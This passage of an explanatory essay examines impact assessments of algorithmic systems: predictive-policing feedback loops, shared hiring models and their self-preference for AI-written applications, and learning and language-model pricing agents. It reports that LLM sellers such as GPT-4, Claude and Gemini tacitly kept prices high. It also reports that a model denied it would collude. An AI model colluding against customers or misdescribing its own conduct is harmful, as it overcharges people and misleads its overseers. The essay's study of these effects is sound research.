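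Many departments never fed arrests into the program. In a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, the algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Each day, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of days. There were about twice as many arrests in the areas marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but crime was also higher there, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

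This is decent evidence against an immediate effect on whom the police arrest, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop. Police used the algorithm's predictions on some days and the analysts' on others, in the same streets, and both kinds of day contributed to the same crime records. A slow drift in those records would have affected both and might not have shown up as a difference between them. PredPol's founders also took part in the study.

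The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The predictions fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents, and mirrored existing patterns of arrest. This would be expected if the starting balls decide the outcome, although differences in reported crime could produce the same map. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the areas PredPol marked were the same on days it marked them as on days it didn't. Almost no department would say whether officers had gone where the program sent them, and if they mostly hadn't, there was little feedback from the predictions to later arrests.

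*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best evidence on how patrols affect the records. In November 2019, PredPol changed the crime types behind its maps in a large US jurisdiction, but continued to compute the old boxes without sending them to officers. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones that they didn't. In the boxes officers saw, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose, and traffic incidents probably did too.

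So the direction of the loop depends on the crime. Patrols that deter burglary reduce burglary records, which lowers the next prediction for that place. This loop corrects itself, like the prices of two sellers whose factors multiply to less than 1. But patrols add records of offences that officers notice only when they are present, such as traffic violations, and a program that used those records could send officers back to the same place to record more. The jurisdiction did not feed traffic incidents into PredPol, but it did include gunshot calls.

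Recent modelling also gives a more mixed picture than the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated predictive policing in Baltimore using real crime data. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not where the pattern of crime shifted between neighbourhoods during the simulation. Many early programmes have since ended or changed, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), while similar predictions have become part of ordinary police software.

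### Whether the forms would lead an assessor to either loop

None of the official forms binds a US police department, and European police forces come under a separate data protection directive with its own DPIA duty. The forms' questions are still a fair test of what an assessor would notice, and they come close to covering the policing loop.

A police force filling in the data-flow part of the EDPB's template would write that the data come from incident records, some made by its own patrols, and that the program decides where patrols go. The document would then contain both halves of the loop, perhaps a few pages apart, but no field requires the assessor to connect them.

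The answers in two other fields could even be falsely reassuring. One field is for measures of data quality. Every record may be accurate even though the records as a whole over-represent the places officers visit. The other is for evidence that the processing works as intended. In the urn's final state, all patrols go to B and all discovered crime is in B, so the program would appear to predict perfectly.

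The questions in the Government of Canada's questionnaire that come closest to covering this feedback loop concern the source of the data, measures against bias, and whether the algorithm will "learn and evolve as it is used". A police department that adds new records daily but keeps its formula fixed might reasonably answer no to the last question. The AI Act's rule on biased outputs that return as inputs describes the loop better, but the rule may not apply because the Act's list of high-risk police uses does not mention maps of places.

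An assessor who reads about similar systems will probably find the hazard anyway. For instance, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of crime-hotspot maps. Finding the hazard would depend less on the assessor's reading if the form included the question "Does the system's output affect which data you will collect next?" The police force can answer this because it has the patrol plans, the crime records and the list of inputs, and it can then measure how strong the effect is.

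Bordeebook could also have answered yes to that question, since any seller expects rivals to look at its price. But it would not have known whether the product of the two factors was 0.99 or 1.27.

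## Hiring: one model used by many employers, and AI judging applications written by AI

An employer in the EU that uses AI to sift job applications will commonly have to write a DPIA, because the software uses personal data to judge people and can keep them from getting a job. The AI Act also treats such software as high-risk, though it doesn't require most private employers to carry out a FRIA. So in hiring, unlike in the booksellers' case, somebody usually assesses the system. It is still easy to miss the hazards that arise when many employers use the same model and when applicants use AI to write applications that an employer's AI then reads.

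### The arithmetic of a shared model

Say the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects 30% of them. If the ten decisions are independent, the share of applicants whom every employer rejects is

0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059

or about six in a million. If all ten employers use the same model with the same threshold, they reject the same people, and the share is 30%, or 300,000 in a million. This is the extreme case of model monoculture, the use of the same or closely related models by many parties, so that their errors coincide.

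Each employer's assessment would contain the same figure, 30%, in both cases. The average applicant also gets past seven of the ten employers either way. But with independent decisions nearly everybody gets past several, while with a shared model 70% of applicants get past all ten and the rest get past none. Even a little variety makes a large difference, provided the models really are unrelated:

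| Unrelated models, shared equally among ten employers | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

Full independence is too generous a comparison, because employers without any software also agree about weak applicants. Suppose half the applicants have a 50% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half 10%. The average is still 30%, but the share rejected everywhere becomes

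0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.00049

or 490 in a million. That is 80 times the earlier figure without any monoculture, though still a long way from 300,000.

Monoculture also makes severity hard to score in a DPIA. One rejection out of ten does an applicant little harm, but ten out of ten may shut them out of an occupation. An employer can't tell which of these it is contributing to, because it doesn't know where else the person applied or what software those employers use.

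### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Monoculture can hurt employers too, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Every ranking is a noisy version of the true order. The two human evaluators make independent mistakes, but firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

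In a small example of how the loss comes about, two firms each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is good and the other two are equally unsuitable. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm ranks her first 64% of the time, second 24% and last 12%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, so one of them gets her unless she is ranked last, which is 88% of the time.

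If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that picks first misses her 40% of the time. The other firm then misses her only if its own list puts the remaining weak candidate above her, which has a probability of 0.15 + 0.25/2 = 0.275. The chance that both miss her is

0.4 × 0.275 = 0.11

so one of them gets her 89% of the time. A less accurate second opinion is worth more here than a repeat of the first one. Yet each firm, looking only at its own chance of hiring her, has reason to choose the algorithm:

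| A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.5% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.2% | 44.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms adopt it, and both end up at 44.0% instead of 44.5%.

The general theorem has two main conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the top two candidates in π. When the rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in π must on average be better than the runner-up:

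E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

A firm that picks second then gains from a fresh ranking. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm that picks second does better, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people in total with their own evaluators.

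The proof works by varying the algorithm's accuracy. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator if the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, and prefers the algorithm if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But a firm using its own evaluator does better when its rival also uses a human, so at that accuracy both firms would gain if they both switched from the algorithm to human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, yet both are still worse off than if they both used human evaluators.

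The theorem proves only that a shared algorithm does harm at some levels of accuracy. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the good candidate last only 10% of the time would beat the two evaluators. Later work suggests that employers can limit the loss. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) shows in simulations that a shared algorithm that averages the estimates of many separate ones can match or beat them, because every hiring decision then uses all the information. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds large gains when firms account for competition over the same candidates instead of just following the ranking. The risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in the markets modelled in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026).

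These results are more reassuring about the overall quality of hiring than about what happens to individual applicants. An averaged algorithm may make fewer mistakes, but if every employer uses it, the applicants it wrongly rejects are still rejected everywhere.

### How alike different models are

Buying from different vendors helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Part of the gap may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies,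 which suggests that better models won't bring more variety.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Using a mixture of models therefore avoids most of the exclusion caused by a single model, but leaves far more than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been poor applicants whom any sensible employer would turn down.

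Monoculture also had a benefit for applicants in a fuller simulation, where each firm had one post and went down its ranked list until it filled it. When all firms used the same model, the top-ranked applicants got several offers and could choose among them, so those who found work got jobs they liked better. Sending more applications also mattered less. When firms ranked people at random, applicants to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as applicants to a single firm, but they were only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This helps people who can't send many applications, but it also means that applying widely does less to make up for a low score.

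In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two applicants for an interview, across 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model's choice were a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for models trained only to predict text and 17.3% for the versions further trained to follow instructions.

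Most of the increase seems to come from an improvement in the finished models, which paid more attention to qualifications and so agreed more about who was the better match. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants, and exclusion reached 20.1% for the older group against 14.5% for the younger. An employer that tested its own model properly could find the age bias, but it would not learn that most other employers' models had the same bias, or how often an older applicant would therefore meet it again. The experiment used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, so these percentages may not carry over to real hiring.

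### Models that prefer their own writing

The other hazard can arise with a single employer. Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their applications, and the employer's model may favour text like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measured this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. A model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same person and chose the stronger.

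The researchers define self-preference as the probability that a model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the alternative. After they controlled for measurable features of the writing, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Three models still chose their own summaries when human judges thought the person's version was better. Preferences between one model's text and another's were weaker and mixed, and GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own.

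In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and a majority vote among the main model and two small models that showed little self-preference.

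| Model | Self-preference at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but the table reports only bias. Two small models that can outvote a large one might be worse at recognising a good applicant, and an employer would need to check that separately.

A test on human-written résumés would miss a hiring model's preference for text in its own style. Suppose the model scores each application as q + b, where q reflects the applicant's merits and b is a bonus for that style. If people wrote every résumé in the test, no applicant gets the bonus and the ranking depends on q alone. The bonus also cancels out if every applicant uses the employer's model. It distorts the ranking when some applicants use that model and others don't, which is probably the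 normal situation. A test for bias by sex or race could also find none if, for example, men and women use the model equally often.

The effect is probably smaller when the employer's model is given more than a summary. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine models score them. The most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the evaluators were given only the letter, but the largest gain was 0.12 when they were also given the CV. Even so, in the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, the mismatch pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates out of the top half. Ordinary noise in the scores pushed out roughly another two.

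The same study gives a reason to test the whole hiring process, not just the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs. As Pagan and colleagues point out, employers usually don't know which tools their applicants used. Employers can still test the process by having several popular models write applications for the same invented candidates and comparing the scores. The researchers recommend that impact assessments of hiring tools include this test and repeat it periodically. Repeating it matters because applicants can switch to a new writing tool while the employer's system stays the same.

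### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether a court can treat one vendor's software, used by many employers, as a single practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 positions. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to all of them, even if its effects differed between employers. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue, including some that did not involve AI.

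In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies discrimination and says its technology considers only job qualifications. In July the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

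The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that recruiters make the decisions about applicants. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

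If the numbers are right, that last argument weakens the case that the AI caused the rejections. It also means that applicants can learn little from a rejection, which looks the same with or without the AI. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### What a vendor can and cannot see

If one vendor serves thousands of employers, having the vendor do the assessment would help a good deal. Workday, for example, acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have switched on AI features. It hosts the applicants' data and, with a customer's consent, can look up the score its skills-matching feature gave a person. A vendor in that position could count the people who get low scores from many customers, which no single employer can do.

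Workday would need permission first, because its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. Its lawyer couldn't confirm what age-related information its customers collect, although the judge thought graduation years would often serve as a proxy for age. According to Workday, the data the parties had exchanged by November 2026 contained no ages. These obstacles come from contracts and record-keeping, so vendors and employers could remove many of them, for example by agreeing to share anonymous counts.

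Even full access to the vendor's records would leave other gaps. The vendor may not know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, or which AI tool wrote the application. It also doesn't see the scores from competing products. If five of its customers and five of a competitor's customers rejected the same person, its records would include only five of those rejections. Since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, the vendor could greatly underestimate how many people are rejected everywhere they apply.

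Bone and colleagues conclude that regulators should run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. Existing rules do not require this. New York City's Local Law 144 makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied correlations between models or between firms that share one. A regulator could send the same invented applications to every major hiring product and count how many candidates all of them reject. The regulator would not need real applicants' data, but it would need the settings and cut-off scores that employers use, which only the employers and their vendors have.

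## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, and a price of 23 million dollars earned neither seller anything. A program can instead learn from its results to keep its price high, which is profitable as long as the rival's program does the same. Customers may then overpay for years without any sign of a fault.

### Two meanings of collusion

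*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in calling high prices collusion only where rewards and punishments keep them high. A seller that keeps its price high continues to earn high profits, while one that undercuts its rivals loses more from their reaction than it gained in extra sales. Without that punishment, a high price may just be a mistake that a rival will soon exploit by charging less.

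Under competition law, collusion is generally illegal only if the sellers have had some contact. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach an agreement. A seller that watches its rival's prices and adapts to them on its own breaks neither rule, even if prices stay high as a result. This is tacit collusion, and it can still meet the economist's definition of collusion.

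### Two programs that learned to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple learning programs would arrive at tacit collusion without anybody telling them to. They built a market with two sellers that set their prices at the same moment, see the result, and then do it again. Each unit costs a seller 1. The share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

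where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. The final 1 stands for buying nothing. A seller that cuts its price therefore wins customers from its rival and also some who would have stayed at home.

The two benchmarks are the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both sellers would charge.

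| | Price | Each seller's profit per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can cut to about 1.67 and earn 41.2 for one round. Suppose the other then charges the competitive price forever, so that both earn 22.29 from then on. Write δ for what one unit of profit in the next round is worth to a seller now. Keeping the price high is the better choice if

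δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) = 0.39

The researchers set the discount factor δ at 0.95, so the sellers had good reason to keep prices high if they could learn that rivals would respond to a price cut.

Each seller used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. It kept a table with one entry for each combination of remembered prices and next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. After every round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

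new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

In the main version, the learning speed α was 0.15. The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had neither the demand formula nor a way to communicate.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the outcome as

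Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimentation, average Δ lay between 70% and 90%. If both sellers charge 1.78, for example, each earns about 32.3 and Δ is 87%.

Economists don't count high profits alone as collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested whether the programs punished price cuts. Once the programs had settled, they forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both price as they had learned to. For a pair that had settled at 1.78, a cut to 1.58 raises the first program's profit from 32.3 to about 35.5 in that round. In the next round, the rival drops its price to about 1.55, the first program charges about the same, and each earns only about 25. Prices usually climb back within five to seven rounds. Over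 the whole episode, the program that cut its price loses about 3% of its discounted profit, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

After a small forced price cut, both programs charged less than the cut price before they returned to the old level. We would not expect this further drop if the programs were just drifting back to a stable price, so the result is good evidence of punishment.

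### Objections to the experiment

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn, or about eight years at five minutes a round. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if the firm's competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulated markets first.

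When trained programs were paired with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again quickly. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower level than before. Earlier training therefore helps programs coordinate with a new partner, but most of the coordination is specific to the original pair. An assessor who briefly tested a trained program against an unfamiliar rival would see prices not far from competitive and could easily approve it.

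Another objection is that the high prices may have been errors by programs that never found the competitive response. Calvano and colleagues have a good answer for their own design. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival, ended up close to competition. Short-sighted programs did too. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the profit gain Δ fell to 16%, and the coarse list of available prices could account for up to 12 points of that. In about half the sessions of the main version, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned.

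Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices can end up competitive or not depending on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. Adding sellers also weakens collusion, though slowly, with Δ at 64% for three sellers and 56% for four. The simulations show that programs can collude tacitly, but not how often they do so in real markets.

### What happened at German petrol stations

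The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied the prices of every German station from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations bought it.

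The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these three weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, mostly in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

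A station that buys software may also differ in other ways, such as having a better manager. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for the brand's decision to support it. Head office may subsidise software across the brand, and that decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

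In areas with two stations, they compared margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) with those in areas where neither station had adopted:

| Stations that had probably adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

These figures imply a margin of about 8.4 cents before adoption. Suppose the owner of one station had tried the software and measured its effects carefully. The margin would have stayed the same, and the owner could have reported truthfully that the software did not raise prices. Suppose the station across the road had later installed software too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, so the first owner's assessment would have been finished long before the increase, and the owner's own software might not have changed at all.

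The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Assad and the other researchers estimated it at 28% in a 2020 version of their paper. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, reported almost 40% in a summary of the version accepted for publication. The accepted version covered areas with two or three stations. It used four signs of adoption, including how a station reacted to oil prices and local weather, and counted only about 20% of stations as adopters. Even with the new method, margins in these areas rose only if all stations adopted (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of Political Economy*).

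Stations without local competitors saw no significant increase in margins. Better demand forecasts should have raised margins at those stations too, so they are a less likely explanation for the increase elsewhere. The way prices moved also fits tacit collusion. Where both stations had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

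The study can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. One vendor, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany, according to Harrington (2024), and shared software might coordinate competitors more directly than separate programs would. Higher prices also don't have to come from punishment. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show in a model that fast automated pricing can raise prices without the usual collusive strategies, even when only one firm has the better technology. The German result for a single adopter doesn't fit the model's prediction for one firm, but the result for two adopters could have more than one cause.

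### Sellers that use language models

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, were the first to show that these models can also keep prices high. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each seller's model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

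The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profit, and the other stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. An assessor who read both versions would have no obvious reason to worry about either.

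To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. On average, the model then set a price 0.039 higher than it had originally. For comparison, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Plans to avoid a price war therefore explain at least part of the high prices.

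The researchers first tested several models with no competitor. They picked GPT-4 because it reached a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs. A seller with no rivals should charge the monopoly price, so a firm that bought the model based on this test would have considered it competent. Asking the model would not have revealed the risk of collusion either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

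In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, which gives

Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 43%

This is well below the near-monopoly profits of GPT-4 but still far from competition, after two years in which the models had improved greatly.

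### Markets with different models

Real competitors may buy different models or give them different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined these differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
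| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents reduced the markup, as did having four or more sellers. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The effect of patience seems to depend on how a firm words its instructions. Keppo and colleagues told some agents to maximise profit over a short horizon, and their prices fell. When Fish and colleagues only told GPT-4 that earlier profit was better than later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the models wrote about price wars more often.

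*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, in markets with four sellers. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In these markets, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
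| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because of high prices, not hard competition. Its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both customers and sellers. Four of the 20 markets with only Gemini had a similar problem. Prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had opened, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. An authority that measured only profits would have missed both cases.

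Testing a model only against copies of itself can also mislead. A firm that tested DeepSeek this way would measure a Δ of 24% and might conclude that the risk was modest. If two of its three competitors then used Gemini, the figure could be 73%. Markets with mixed models had a lower average Δ than markets with a single model (31% against 40%), but chance could easily explain the gap. None of the effects of particular mixtures, including a large drop when every seller used a different model, remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Mixing models doesn't reliably lower prices, although in hiring it reduces the number of people whom every employer rejects.

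Many of these high prices would also not count as collusion under the economists' test. After the first 30 rounds, sellers that used Gemini cut their prices in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and those that used Claude only 18%. A single seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per potential customer by cutting its price to 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price, so the high prices lasted partly because few sellers tried to exploit them. Stronger models might undercut more, or they might learn to punish undercutting. In the mixed markets, sellers that used DeepSeek tended to price slightly below the others and earned the most. Sellers that used Gemini did much to keep the price up but earned less than those that used DeepSeek or Claude. A rule that penalised sellers for raising the price would therefore often miss the ones that profited from it.

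### Why a DPIA may never begin, and what competition law covers

Like the two booksellers, a German petrol station that installs pricing software would probably need neither a DPIA nor a FRIA. The software can work with the station's own prices and sales, its rivals' prices, the cost of oil and the weather, none of which identifies a customer.

Software that sets a different price for each customer uses personal data and may well require a DPIA. The assessor would ask whether the price is unfair to that customer or reveals something about them. The assessor might not consider the rival's software, because the two sellers need not exchange any personal data.

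A station's owner can see the rival's prices but not what sets them. A software vendor knows its own customers, while the German authority that collects the prices can see the pattern across all stations but not the programs behind it. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software and test worrying programs in simulated markets to find any that punish price cuts. Judging by the experiments, such a test would need to give the programs time to adapt to each other and should include the models that competitors use. It should also measure prices directly, since models can keep them high with little punishment of price cuts.

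Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law in most countries. Recent legal changes in the United States mainly concern software that competitors share. In the best-known case, the US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents to each of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old.

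Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to price data reduced the markup from 22% to 7%, which they see as support for the government's theory. The support is partial, because they gave one seller less data than the other, whereas the settlement restricts confidential data for all of RealPage's customers. Such a restriction would have done little in the German petrol market, where prices are public by law.

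New York passed a law in October 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several landlords and recommends prices or lease terms. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that several firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. The definition does not cover two sellers' separate programs that learn from public prices. It arguably covers a language model that both sellers rent, but using the model would break the California law only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

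In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Justice Department, said that no company can claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that "'the model did it' is not compliance." A firm might reasonably respond by testing its program together with its competitors' programs, but competition law gives it a reason not to ask them for details. In 2023 the law firm Winston & Strawn advised companies to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication between competitors.

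## The market crash of 6 May 2010 and how failures cascade

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). This "flash crash" is an unusually well-documented cascade among automated systems owned by different firms. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

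### From one large order to a five-second pause

The crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. News about European government debt had made investors cautious, and by 2:30 pm orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to about $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 pm, a fund manager, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts to protect its shares against a fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explained that the manager used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

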